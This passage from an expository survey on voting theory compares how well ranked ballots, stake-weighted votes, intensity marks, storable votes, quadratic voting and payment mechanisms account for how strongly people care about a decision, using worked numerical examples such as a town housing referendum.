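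The two people get an average total utility of 1.583 from the Borda count and 1.625 from Kim's rule. If the designer could see their utilities, he could achieve 1.639. The extra information therefore recovers three quarters of the Borda count's loss, which is only about 3%.

Kim proves that some incentive compatible cardinal rule beats every ordinal rule whenever there are at least five people with the same distribution of utilities and no option is more popular in advance. With two or four people, he also assumes that the middle option is worth no more on average than the midpoint between the best and the worst. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. With more than three options, the rule in his proof differs from the best ordinal rule only if everyone has the same top three, which will rarely happen in a large group. Kim does not try to find the best cardinal rule, which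 he considers difficult to derive.

### Options on a line

The options in many decisions have a natural order, such as a small, medium and large budget. Gershkov and colleagues assume that people differ in one private trait, such as their taste for public spending, and that people with more of it prefer larger budgets. They use a version of successive voting, the method of most European parliaments. Members vote yes or no on each option in turn and stop at the first to get enough votes. Parliaments usually require the same majority at each step, but in this version the required majority falls from one option to the next.

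Suppose a committee of nine members is choosing a budget, and each member's trait x is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The small budget is worth 0 to a member, the medium one x − 0.2, and the large one 2x − 0.8. Members with x below 0.2 like the small budget best, those with x above 0.6 like the large one best, and the rest like the medium one best. At each step, the committee should stop if those who prefer the current budget to the next would lose more in total by moving on than the others would gain. If the average loss is L and the average gain is G, this requires more than n × G / (L + G) votes, the same calculation as for a qualified majority in a yes-or-no decision:

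| Step | Average loss from moving on (L) | Average gain from moving on (G) | Votes needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, or go on to medium | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Medium, or go on to large | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 |

If neither vote succeeds, the committee adopts the large budget. It only has to compare neighbouring budgets, because if the small budget gets seven votes and fails, those seven members are more than enough to pass the medium one.

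The falling requirement also encourages sincere voting. Suppose the small budget needed four votes and the medium one then needed eight. Three members wanted the small budget, five wanted the large one, and Anna wanted the medium one. If she voted against the small budget, the medium one would get only four votes and the large one would win. So if she liked the large budget least, she would vote for the small one. If the requirements were eight and then four, voting against the small budget could not make her lose the medium one in this way. Gershkov and colleagues show that under falling requirements, sincere voting is always optimal for a member if the others vote sincerely, even if she knows exactly what they want.

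They also show that successive voting can reproduce every deterministic rule that is anonymous, picks any option that everyone ranks first, and makes honesty optimal whatever the others do. In 1991, the German parliament used successive voting to choose the capital. With 658 members and four options, there were 47,698,420 such rules. The formula finds the best one if people's traits are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and if the ratio of L to G rises from each step to the next.

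Intensity affects the requirements set in advance, through L and G, but not how votes are counted. In large populations, the best requirements achieve nearly as much welfare as would be possible with full information. But a designer who knows the distribution of preferences in a large population already knows which option is probably best, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Gershkov and colleagues prove it by considering a rule that picks the option that is probably best unless everyone agrees on another.

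### Why hidden stakes still do not count

Efficiency and honesty still conflict when there are three or more options, because Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem holds for any number of options. They credit Ehlers and co-authors (2020) with an earlier version for people whose beliefs about others do not depend on their own utilities.

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, also show which information honest rules can use. Suppose Anna values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, Carla values them at 100, 90 and 0, and they have the same beliefs about the other voters. Carla's utilities are Anna's multiplied by 100, so the two would rank any sets of chances over the options the same way. If a rule gave them different chances and both preferred the same set, the woman who didn't get it would copy the other's ballot. An honest rule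 can therefore treat them differently only if both are indifferent between the two sets, and Ehlers and colleagues prove that this is possible only for a negligible set of utilities. Outside those cases, the rule can use the ratio between Anna's values for the compromise and her favourite, which is nine tenths, but not the size of her stake.

This matters a great deal when stakes are unequal. Take Kim's two-person example again, and multiply each person's utilities by 1 or 9, with equal probability, so that only she knows which. The average totals become:

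| Rule | Expected total utility |
|---|---|
| Borda count | 7.92 |
| Kim's cardinal rule | 8.13 |
| Upper limit for any honest rule | 8.19 |
| Full information | 8.85 |

Kim's rule now recovers only about a fifth of what the Borda count loses. Most of the remaining loss comes from hidden stakes, and no rule for a single decision can recover that part while giving people reason to report honestly.

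Ehlers and colleagues also consider rules under which small changes in reported utilities cause only small changes in a person's chances. Kim's rule does not meet this condition, because a person's chances jump at the cutoff. Other rules meet it and still use intensity, while keeping honest reporting optimal. In one of their examples, a person who values the middle option at m gets it with probability m/2, her favourite with probability 1/2 − m²/4, and her worst option otherwise. As m rises, she gives up more of her chance of getting her favourite, at a rate that makes honesty optimal.

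It takes a stronger condition, uniform continuity, to force honest rules to use only rankings. Under this condition, people whose utilities differ by less than some fixed amount must get almost the same chances, however little they have at stake. So the rule must give almost the same chances to someone with utilities of 0.001, 0.0009 and 0 as to someone with 0.001, 0.0001 and 0. But an honest continuous rule ignores the size of stakes, so it must treat these two people like others with 1, 0.9 and 0 and with 1, 0.1 and 0. Repeating the argument with ever smaller stakes shows that all four people must get exactly the same chances. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) calls the condition a strong one, and it is hard to see why a designer should insist on it. The argument depends on people who hardly care about any of the options, and it doesn't apply if everyone's utilities run from 0 to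 1, as they do in Kim's example.

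## How much welfare a ballot can lose in the worst case

The best thresholds, voting weights and points for each rank all depend on how people's utilities are distributed. A designer who doesn't know the distribution can still ask how badly a rule might do. In 2006, Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a measure of this, which they called distortion:

distortion of a rule = the largest possible value of (welfare of the best option / welfare of the option the rule picks)

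A voting rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's welfare to the welfare of the option the rule picks, across every number of voters and every set of utilities that fits their rankings. This assumes that utilities cannot be negative and that people rank the options honestly. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option, and a rule with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the welfare available. If the rule uses chance, the ratio uses its expected welfare.

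### No guarantee without limits on stakes

Suppose Anna prefers A to B, Ben prefers B to A, and a deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) picks A. If A is worth 0.01 to Anna, B is worth 1 to Ben, and the other option is worth 0 to each, the rule produces welfare of 0.01 when it could have produced 1. The ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as Anna's 0.01 shrinks towards 0. If the rule picks B, the same argument works with the two values swapped, so every deterministic rule has infinite distortion. Flanigan and colleagues give this proof for an evenly split electorate, and note that the housing referendum, where the ratio is 1,000 to 90, or about 11, is essentially the same case.

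A coin toss between A and B picks the better option half the time, so its distortion is at most 2. With m options, drawing lots achieves at least 1/m of the best option's welfare, so its distortion is at most m. No rule has a better guarantee, because when each option is the favourite of an equal share of voters, some option wins with probability 1/m or less, and its supporters may be the only people who care about the result. In the worst case, then, a rule that ignores the ballots does as well as any that uses them. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, call this case degenerate and conclude that rankings reveal little about welfare unless something restricts people's utilities.

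### When everyone's utilities add up to 1

The usual restriction is that each person's utilities sum to 1. Someone who cares about a single option values it at 1, and someone who is indifferent values each of the m options at 1/m. Under this restriction, plurality voting has distortion at most m². With n voters, the winner has at least n/m first places, and each voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to them, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No option's welfare can exceed n, so the best option has at most m² times the winner's welfare.

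Other deterministic rules cannot do much better. A construction from Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, shows why. Take 100 voters and five options. A, B, C and D each have 25 first places, and everyone ranks E second. If the rule picks E, it may turn out that people value only their favourites, in which case E is worth nothing and the distortion is infinite. If the rule picks A, the utilities may be these:

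| Voters | Value of A to each | Value of E to each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 who rank A first | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 75 who rank B, C or D first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total welfare | 5 | 42.5 |

A's supporters are indifferent among all five options, while the other voters like E as much as their favourites. The rule picks A, which gives a total welfare of 5, while E would give 42.5, a ratio of 8.5. Picking B, C or D would have an equally bad worst case. With m options the ratio is m(m − 2)/2 + 1, or 4,901 for 100 options. Voters who rank E second may value it as much as their favourite or not at all, and their ballots are the same in both cases.

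Rules that use chance can have a much lower distortion, of order √m for m options. Boutilier and co-authors proved in 2015 that no such rule can guarantee a distortion below about √m/2. Ebadian and colleagues designed the stable lottery rule, which keeps it below 2√m. With 100 options, the rule uses committees of ten options each. It draws a committee at random, with probabilities chosen so that, for any single option, fewer than a tenth of voters on average prefer that option to every member of the committee. Such probabilities always exist. Half the time, the rule then picks a random member of the committee. Otherwise, it picks one of the 100 options at random.

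To see why this works, call the best option X and its total welfare W. Most voters like some member of the committee at least as much as X, so the committee's ten members together are worth at least as much to them as X. Fewer than n/10 voters, on average, prefer X to all ten, and each of them loses at most 1. The ten members therefore have a combined welfare of at least W − n/10, and a random member has a tenth of that on average. A random draw from all 100 options yields n/100, because everyone's utilities sum to 1. Averaging the two halves gives

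½ × (W − n/10)/10 + ½ × n/100 = W/20

so the distortion is at most 20. This is far below 4,901, but a guarantee of one twentieth of the possible welfare is weak, and few cities would let a draw from all 100 options settle half their decisions.

These bounds assume honest rankings. The harmonic rule gives voters a reason to rank honestly. It too picks an option at random half the time. Otherwise, an option's chance is proportional to its points, and it gets 1 point from each voter who ranks it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Each ballot adds a fixed amount of probability to the option at each rank, with more for higher ranks, so a voter does best to rank the options in her true order of preference. The rule's distortion is of order √(m log m). As Ebadian and colleagues report, Bhaskar and co-authors proved in 2018 that no rule that always rewards honesty can improve on this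 order, so in this model requiring that a rule reward honesty adds little to the distortion.

### Weighting votes by stakes

Flanigan and colleagues assume that the designer knows each person's stake, but they do not restrict people's utilities. A stakes function calculates each person's stake from their utilities, for example by taking the maximum, the sum or the range (the gap between the highest and lowest). Votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, so a renter with a stake of 100 counts as much as 100 homeowners with stakes of 1.

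If votes are weighted by range, plurality's distortion is at most m. To see why, subtract a constant from each person's utilities so that her worst option is worth 0. This can only increase the distortion, so any bound on the new distortion also holds for the original. Each person's favourite is now worth her range, which is also the weight of her vote. If the weights add up to S, no option's total welfare can exceed S. The winner receives at least S/m of the weighted vote, so its welfare is at least S/m. With two options, the weighted vote does better than this bound, because it compares total gains directly and so always picks the better option.

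No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below m − 1, whatever stakes function it uses. In the example with five options, suppose that all 100 voters value both their favourite and E at 1 and everything else at 0. E is worth 100 in total, and each of the others is worth 25. But if the voters valued only their favourites, E would be worth nothing, and a rule that picked it would have infinite distortion. The rule must therefore pick one of the others, which gives a ratio of 4. Everyone has the same stake, so the weights make no difference.

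Most of the well-known rules gain no guarantee from stakes. Suppose three people submit these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | B | A | C | D |
| Ben | C | A | B | D |
| Carla | D | A | B | C |

A wins under the Borda count and beats every other option by two votes to one. But if each person values only their favourite, A gives nobody any welfare. Weighting the votes by stake doesn't help, because all three people have the same stake. Flanigan and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that can pick an option nobody ranks first has infinite distortion, even with perfect knowledge of stakes. This ordering of the rules is the reverse of the one for average welfare, where the Borda count was best if utilities were evenly spread. Flanigan and colleagues concede that their result may be too pessimistic, since many voters may rank the winner first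 in typical elections.

The choice of stakes function matters too. Someone who values every option at 1 has nothing at stake, but her utilities have the largest possible sum. Giving her extra votes can do real damage:

| Rule | Equal votes | Weighted by range | Weighted by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | infinite | at most m | order m² |
| Borda count | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Stable lottery rule | order m | order √m | order √m |

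Flanigan and colleagues show that, for rules that use chance, no stakes function that doubles when all of a person's utilities double can improve on order √m by more than a logarithmic factor.

Officials would have to estimate the stakes. If no estimate is more than δ times too high, and none is too low, the distortion grows by a factor of at most δ. Only relative weights matter, so the bound also covers underestimates. If officials estimate some people's stakes at twice their true value and others' at a fifth, δ is 10. The proof treats each error as part of the person's utilities. Overstating a renter's stake by a factor of 3 has the same effect on the vote as tripling all her utilities, which changes the welfare of any option by a factor of at most 3.

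In the first town's housing vote, officials who estimated a renter's stake at 10 instead of 100 would still get the right result, because acceptance would win by 100 to 90. If they estimated it at 8, the proposal would fail and welfare would be lower by a factor of 11. In the second town, where everyone has 1 at stake, giving each of the ten supporters a weight of 10 would pass the proposal and produce a welfare of 10 instead of 90. So a rough estimate is useful where stakes differ by orders of magnitude, but it can do harm where they are equal. Where officials cannot weight votes, Flanigan and colleagues suggest letting people reveal their stakes by dividing a fixed amount of voting power among several issues.

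### What it means to put everyone on one scale

Assuming that everyone's utilities sum to 1 means assuming that everyone has the same stake, measured by that sum. Flanigan and colleagues prove that this assumption has the same effect on distortion as leaving utilities unrestricted and weighting each vote by the voter's sum. The equivalence also holds when stakes are measured by the range, the maximum or any other measure that doubles when all of a person's utilities double.

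In one direction the proof is immediate, since weighting votes by stakes changes nothing if the stakes are equal. For the other direction, suppose Anna values three options at 6, 3 and 0, so that her range is 6. Replace her with six people who submit her ranking and value the options at 1, 0.5 and 0. Each of the six has a stake of 1, and together they value every option exactly as much as Anna did. After doing this for every voter, an ordinary vote among the copies has the same result as the weighted vote among the original people, and the ratio between any two options' welfare is the same as before. (Fractional stakes require a larger number of copies, and irrational ones a mild condition on the rule.)

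The lemma lets researchers transfer every bound from one setting to the other, which is how Flanigan and colleagues obtain their result for the stable lottery rule. It also shows that, in a city with unequal stakes, the classical bounds limit the loss of actual welfare only if votes are weighted. If each person has one vote, the bounds limit the loss of a total in which a renter's stake of 100 and a homeowner's stake of 1 both count as 1.

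### Costs as distances

Other work places people and options in a space and treats the distance between a person and an option as her cost if that option wins. Distortion is then the total cost of the chosen option divided by the lowest total cost available. Suppose A and B are 2 km apart. Anna lives halfway between them and votes for A, and Ben lives at B and votes for B. Their costs are 1 and 2 if A wins, and 1 and 0 if B wins. The totals are 3 and 1, so a rule that picks A has a distortion of 3. A rule that picks B does equally badly if Anna lives at A and Ben lives halfway, with the same votes. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, recount how later work lowered the best known guarantee for any number of options from 5 to 4.236 and finally to 3, which is the best possible for deterministic rules.

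The bound is low because distances limit how unequal stakes can be. Nobody can lose more from a switch between two options than the distance between them, and anyone nearly indifferent must be at least about half that distance from each. The first town fits this model if "accept" and "reject" are 100 apart and the renters are at "accept". A homeowner who is only 1 closer to "reject" must then be at least 49.5 from it and 50.5 from "accept". At those minimum distances, the town's total distance is 5,455 from "reject" and 4,545 from "accept". The difference is 910, as before, but the ratio has dropped from 11 to 1.2 because each homeowner now adds about 50 to both totals. A distortion of 3 in this model is therefore not comparable with a distortion of 3 when utilities are gains.

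### Marking strong preferences on a ranking

In the example with Anna and Ben, it would help to know that Ben cares more than Anna about which option is nearer. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) studies rules that use such information. According to Flanigan and colleagues, the designer learns for every pair of options whether the strength of each person's preference exceeds a set threshold, and the guarantee depends on that threshold. If a preference counts as strong when one option is at least twice as near as the other, Ben's preference is strong and Anna's is not, so a rule could pick B.

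Kahng and colleagues turned the idea into a ballot. People rank the options and can mark any step in their ranking as a large one. In the distance model, a mark means that the option above it is at most α times as far away as the option below, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Abbaszadeh and colleagues first assume that people mark every large step and no others, so that a missing mark is informative too. They prove that no deterministic rule can then have a distortion below

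1 + 2 × max(α, (1 − αᵏ)/(1 + αᵏ))

where k is half the number of options, rounded down. If the designer sets α to make this limit as low as possible, it is 1.83 for two options, 2.09 for five, 2.41 for ten and 2.78 for fifty. With many options, then, the marks can do little to improve on 3 in the worst case. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also construct a rule whose distortion is well below 3 when everyone's first mark comes near the top of the ranking. They expect this to be common because people tend to divide options into a few good ones and many bad ones, but they offer no data.

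If marks are voluntary, the guarantee goes back to 3, because it must cover the case where nobody uses them. But with ten options and α = 1/2, for some ballots any deterministic rule that uses only the rankings risks a distortion at least 2.8 times that of the best choice based on both rankings and marks. A city could therefore gain a lot from the marks in some elections, even though it couldn't promise an improvement in advance.

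The pattern is similar when each voter's utilities sum to 1 and a mark means that the next option is worth at most α times as much. Kahng and colleagues show that voluntary marks leave the guarantees at order m² for deterministic rules and √m for randomised ones, although a randomised rule that ignores the marks can do worse by a factor of order √m. Compulsory marks don't improve the order for randomised rules at any α. They might improve it for deterministic rules, but not below m^(5/4). If voters care mainly about their favourites, plurality does well without marks. Its distortion falls to order α²m² + 1 when every voter's second choice is worth at most α times their first.

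All these results assume that voters mark their preferences honestly. Voters give up nothing by marking a preference as strong, so they have the same reason to exaggerate as when they score options from 0 to 100. Even honest marks don't show whose stakes are larger, because each mark compares two options for the same person. In the vote between Anna, who gains 0.01, and Ben, who gains 1, both would mark their preference as strong because the other option is worth nothing to them. So distortion is still infinite if stakes have no limit.

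### Whether the worst cases matter

A city might never encounter ballots and utilities as unfavorable as those in these proofs. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) argue that worst-case distortion is too conservative to help people choose a voting rule. They assume that each person's utility for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution, with values between 0 and 1. For each set of rankings, they calculate the average ratio of the chosen option's welfare to the best option's welfare. They seek a guarantee that holds for every set of rankings, but only on average over the utilities behind them.

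With two options, majority rule maximises this ratio whatever the distribution. With more options, the scoring rule from Apesteguia and colleagues' work comes close to the best expected ratio when there are enough voters or options, but the designer has to know the distribution to set its points. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore propose binomial voting, whose points depend only on the number of options. For five options they are:

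| Rank | Binomial points | Rescaled to run from 1 to 0 | Borda count, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The points for each rank, divided by 32, are the probability that an option at that rank is worth more than the median utility. For example, the second-place option is above the median if at least two of the five draws are, which has a probability of 26/32. With three options, the rule is the same as the Borda count.

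Binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the highest possible expected welfare, where ν is the median of the utility distribution. If the median is 0.5, it achieves at least a quarter of what a designer who knew the distribution could achieve, no matter how many options there are. No deterministic rule has a comparable worst-case guarantee. But the guarantee is weakest when a few utilities are very large and most are tiny. With a median of 0.02, it is only 1%. The rule may do much better in practice, since ν/2 is only a lower bound.

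The independence assumption is a bigger problem for decisions like the housing referendum. If everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, supporters and opponents have equal stakes on average, and a large electorate will almost never contain a minority whose members all care a hundred times as much as the majority. In the first town, the ten supporters all have high stakes because they rent. Majority rule is optimal in Gonczarowski and colleagues' model, but in that town it loses more than nine tenths of the possible welfare.

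## Ballots that make a strong claim costly

Voters can mark a preference as strong without giving anything up, so people with weak preferences have an incentive to do it too. A strong claim becomes believable when it requires a sacrifice that only someone who cares a lot would make. The sacrifice can be money, time and effort, or influence over other decisions. Most of the theorems about average welfare leave these sacrifices out.

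### Giving up influence on another issue

In the earlier example, two people each value a reform at −2, −1, 1 or 2. An ordinary vote with ties broken by a coin toss gives them an expected welfare of 0.75, while a designer who knew both values would achieve 0.875. The difference arises when the two disagree and one cares more.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts from the same example and adds a second decision. In a simple version of the idea, Anna and Ben vote yes or no on two unrelated reforms together, and each marks the reform that matters more to them. If they disagree about a reform and only one of them marked it, that person's vote decides. If they disagree and both or neither marked it, they toss a coin.

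Suppose Anna has 2 at stake on the first reform and 1 on the second. Marking a reform raises her chance of getting her way on it from 5/8 to 7/8, so she gains more by marking the first. She can't mark both, so she can't exaggerate. Expected welfare rises to 0.8125 per decision, which recovers half of the loss. The other half remains because someone who cares equally about both reforms has to mark one.

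On this ballot, Anna compares her own interests with each other, not with Ben's. With a single decision, she would agree in advance to lose ties when her value is 1 in return for winning them when it is 2, but she would then claim a 2 whatever her value. With two decisions, she can make that trade between them herself.

Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to any number of decisions by giving each person a budget of reports. If all four values are equally likely and there are 100 decisions, Anna must report each value exactly 25 times. The rule then adopts each reform whose reported values add up to more than 0. Anna's real values will seldom split so evenly, so she has to misreport some of them. On average, she misreports about 7 values when there are 100 decisions and about 70 when there are 10,000. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports approaches zero, and everyone's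 average utility approaches what a fully informed designer could achieve.

Anna might still try to swap some of her reports, claiming a 2 where she has a 1 and a 1 where she has a 2. The proof uses efficiency to rule this out. The others would see the same mix of reports as before, so their average utility would not change. If Anna gained, the designer could have built her swap into the rule and made her better off without making anyone else worse off, which is impossible if the rule was already ex ante Pareto efficient. The theorem therefore covers every ex ante Pareto efficient rule. Kikuchi and Koriyama showed that no honest rule except dictatorship can meet this standard in a single decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein also show that a person who is as honest as her budget allows gets close to the intended utility whatever the others do. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*,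 Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that one bound in the original definition of approximate honesty was too tight. The theorem holds once the bound is loosened, and the share of lies still vanishes.

The conditions are demanding. The decisions have to be copies of the same problem, each person's values have to be independent from one decision to the next, and the designer has to know how often each value occurs. If Anna has strong feelings on 60 of the 100 reforms, she has to understate ten of them because her budget allows only 50 strong claims.

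### Votes that people can save

In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a method for groups that face their decisions one at a time. Each person receives a new vote for every decision and can either use it or save it for a later one.

In a small variation, Anna and Ben make two decisions in a row, with the same four possible values. Each has one ordinary vote per decision, plus one extra vote to use on either. At the first decision, Anna doesn't yet know how much the second will matter to her, but she expects it to be worth 1.5 on average. So she uses her extra vote if the first is worth 2 to her and saves it if it is worth 1. If Ben does the same, the extra votes show exactly who cares more, and the first decision achieves the full 0.875. The second achieves only 0.75, because anyone who still has an extra vote uses it however much they care. The average is again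 0.8125.

This works only if Anna doesn't know how Ben will vote. If she knew he agreed with her, she would save the extra vote even with 2 at stake. Drexl and Kleiner (2014), in *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making*, study what a committee of two can achieve with rules that keep honesty optimal even for a member who learns the other's current value. Such rules can still respond to intensity. For instance, the committee might adopt any proposal that at least one member wants, unless the other uses one of a limited number of vetoes. A member who uses a veto now has fewer left, so she will save them for proposals she strongly opposes.

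Even so, Drexl and Kleiner find that ordinary voting in every period is often best. Their main condition is that the hazard rate, which is the density of people at a given intensity divided by the share of people above it, does not fall as intensity rises. This means that very strong preferences have to be fairly rare. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet the condition. When it holds, voting has the highest expected welfare of all rules that respect unanimous decisions. If gains and losses are also symmetric, voting does at least as well as every rule that doesn't use chance. In that case, a better rule would have to use chance and sometimes overrule both members when they agree, and simulations suggest that chance adds little.

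The proof treats future influence as a kind of money, which a member spends by using a veto. That member then gets worse decisions later, and under these conditions the pair loses at least as much from those decisions as it gains from a better one today. The result doesn't depend on how patient the members are or how many decisions they face. Jackson and Sonnenschein reach a more favourable conclusion because they assume that each person knows only how often the others hold each value. That assumption is plausible for strangers but less so for two colleagues who discuss every proposal before they vote. Drexl and Kleiner leave open whether their result extends to larger groups.

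### Dividing voting power among several issues

Flanigan and colleagues design a ballot for a city that cannot estimate its residents' stakes, or cannot openly give some groups more votes. Each voter ranks the options in several elections and gives each election a weight. The squares of her weights must add up to at most 1. Each election then uses plurality voting, with each vote multiplied by the weight its voter gave that election.

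Suppose the squares of a voter's weights in two elections must add up to 1. She has stakes of 3 in the first election and 4 in the second, and believes that her chance of changing each result is proportional to the weight she puts on it. She maximizes 3w₁ + 4w₂ with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which have the same ratio as her stakes. If the weights themselves had to add up to 1, she would put everything on the second election, and her ballot would show which election matters more to her but not by how much.

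With more than two options, the stake that voters reveal in this way is the gap between their utility for their favourite and their average utility for the others. Flanigan and colleagues prove that plurality with these weights has a distortion of at most m² for m options, provided everyone's stakes add up to the same total over the whole ballot. (The total is the square root of the sum of their squares.) If one person's total can be up to δ times another's, the bound is

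distortion in each election ≤ δm²

With three options and δ = 2, the chosen option is guaranteed only an eighteenth of the best option's welfare, but plurality voting in a single election has no such guarantee, however small, when stakes have no limit.

The proof assumes that voters rank the options honestly and consider every ranking by the other voters equally likely. In a real city, residents may know that one referendum is close and another has an almost certain outcome. They would then put more weight on the close one even if it mattered less to them. Flanigan and colleagues present the analysis as a proof of concept.

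### Buying votes

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes on a single yes-or-no decision, at a price of v² for v votes. Suppose that getting her way is worth u to Anna, in money, and that each vote she buys has a chance p of changing the result. Then v votes gain her p × u × v on average. One more vote is worth p × u to her and costs about 2v, so she stops buying at

v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their values, and the side with more at stake wins. In the first town's housing referendum, if p is 0.02, each renter buys 1 vote and each homeowner buys a hundredth of a vote. Acceptance wins by 10 votes to 0.9, the same ratio as the two sides' total values, 1,000 to 90.

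Other pricing rules don't have this effect. If every vote cost the same, people with p × u above the price would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v³, a renter with a hundred times as much at stake as a homeowner would buy only ten times as many votes.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that p can't be the same for everyone if all voters choose their purchases optimally. They assume that each person's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, which everyone knows, and that the result shifts gradually from one side to the other when the vote total is near zero. Suppose the reform benefits people on average, so its supporters in a large electorate will almost certainly have more at stake in total. If they bought only a few votes between them, many opponents would each find it worthwhile to buy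 enough to overturn the result alone. If they bought a great many, no single voter could change the result, so the supporters would have no reason to buy that many.

The total settles in between, at a level where hardly anyone would try to overturn the result. When only a narrow range of totals counts as close, a few opponents whose losses are almost the largest possible might still try, and each buys enough votes to defeat the reform single-handedly. Everyone else buys a tiny number, roughly in proportion to their values. The chance that an electorate of N people contains such an extremist is of order 1/N, so extremists defeat worthwhile reforms less often as the electorate grows. When the average value is zero, everyone buys votes roughly in proportion to their value. Lalley and Weyl prove that in all these cases the share of welfare lost falls to zero in large electorates.

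If the average value isn't zero, a qualified majority rule with the right threshold could do nearly as well as quadratic voting in a large electorate, but the designer would need to know the distribution of values to set that threshold. Quadratic voting is more useful to a designer who doesn't know the distribution, because its price formula doesn't depend on it. Voters still need to know enough to judge their chances of changing the result.

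### When the payments leave the group

The formula v = p × u / 2 implies that Anna pays half of what her votes gain her on average. In a large, evenly divided electorate, the payments therefore add up to half of the welfare that the vote gains over a coin toss. If values are spread uniformly around zero, simple majority voting achieves about 87% of the highest possible gain without any payments. Quadratic voting does better only if most of the money goes back to the voters. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that splits each voter's payment equally among the others. A voter's refund doesn't depend on her own purchases, so it gives her no reason to change them.

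Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, consider groups that want a rule under which honesty is each member's best choice, whatever the others do. Quadratic voting doesn't meet this standard, because the best number of votes to buy depends on how the others are likely to vote. The pivotal mechanism is the usual rule that does. People report their values, the group adopts the reform if the values add up to more than 0, and anyone whose report changes the result pays the amount the others lose from the change. If Anna reports 2 and Ben reports −1, the reform passes and Anna pays 1.

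The group can't hand this money back. A refund to Anna may depend only on the others' reports, or she would adjust her own report to increase it. Whatever the others report, Anna could submit a report that leaves no single person able to change the result. Nobody would then pay anything, so there would be no money to refund. Since her refund can't depend on her own report, it has to be zero in every case. This argument applies to every deterministic, anonymous rule of this type that needs no outside money and gives nobody a reason to stay away.

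Drexl and Kleiner give an example with two people whose values are spread uniformly between −3 and 3:

| Method | Expected welfare after payments |
|---|---|
| Both values known | 1 |
| Adopt only if both people want it | 0.75 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 0.5 |

The pivotal mechanism always makes the right decision, but the payments cost more than the better decisions are worth. If the hazard rate doesn't fall as intensity rises, Drexl and Kleiner prove that the best rule of this kind is a qualified majority with no payments and the same threshold as when payments are impossible. They also show that, whatever people's values turn out to be, at least half of the group does as well or better under simple majority than under any of these rules, because the winners get what they want and pay nothing. This may help explain why groups rarely adopt payment schemes.

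Payments can still be worthwhile when nobody knows which side has more at stake. Suppose a city can't tell whether it is the first town or the second, where everyone has 1 at stake. The ballots are identical in both towns, so no threshold gives the right decision in both. Under the pivotal mechanism, the reported values add up to 910 in the first town and −80 in the second, so the city makes the right decision either way. Nobody pays, because no single resident's report changes the result. Drexl and Kleiner prove that, in large populations, the pivotal mechanism beats every qualified majority in situations like this, where the expected number of supporters is the same in two possible states but the average value is positive in one and negative in the other.

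A group of four with values between −3 and 3 can also choose one member at random, let the other three decide using the pivotal mechanism, and give that member their payments. This yields an expected welfare of 1.22, compared with 1.125 under the best voting rule, but the chosen member has no say in the decision.

### Paying with time and effort

Voting also takes time and effort, so people with little at stake may not bother. Suppose every resident of the first town thinks one vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the referendum. On average, a renter then gains 1 by voting and a homeowner gains 0.01. If the burden of voting is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in both groups, half of the renters vote but only one in 200 homeowners does. The expected result is 5 renter votes to 0.45 homeowner votes, which again matches the ratio of 1,000 to 90.

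This depends on both groups having similar voting costs. If renters worked longer hours and their costs ranged from 0 to 30, only one in thirty would vote. Rejection would then win on average, by 0.45 votes to 0.33. A city could shift the result by moving a polling station.

Kwiek treats the time and effort of turning out to vote as one of many kinds of penalty. The cardinals who elect a pope vote repeatedly until one candidate has two thirds of the votes, and many juries and hiring committees also vote until enough members agree. The waiting wears people down, and those who care least have the most reason to give in. Lobbying works similarly, because people who care more put in more effort. Unlike money, the time and effort spent do not go to anyone else.

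Kwiek determines when the loss is worth it by calculating how much each voter should count once the penalties are taken into account. A rule that gives more influence to people above some intensity needs penalties to stop everyone else from claiming that intensity. Voters should therefore be weighted by the inverse hazard rate, which is the share of people above their intensity divided by the density at it, rather than by the intensity itself. If this figure falls as intensity rises, people with stronger preferences should count for less. No rule can do that and still get honest reports, because those people would claim to care less than they do. In that case, the best rule uses weights fixed in advance and no penalties.

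If the figure rises with intensity, penalties are worth imposing. In one of the distributions in Kwiek's example, half of the voters have less than a quarter of the average intensity, but one in twenty has more than four times the average. The best rule then weights voters by the square root of their intensity, so someone who cares a hundred times as much as her neighbour has ten times the influence. Giving her a hundred times the influence would lead to better decisions, but the additional penalties would outweigh the improvement. A voter suffers a penalty only if her side wins and the result would have been different had she reported no intensity.

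### Collusion

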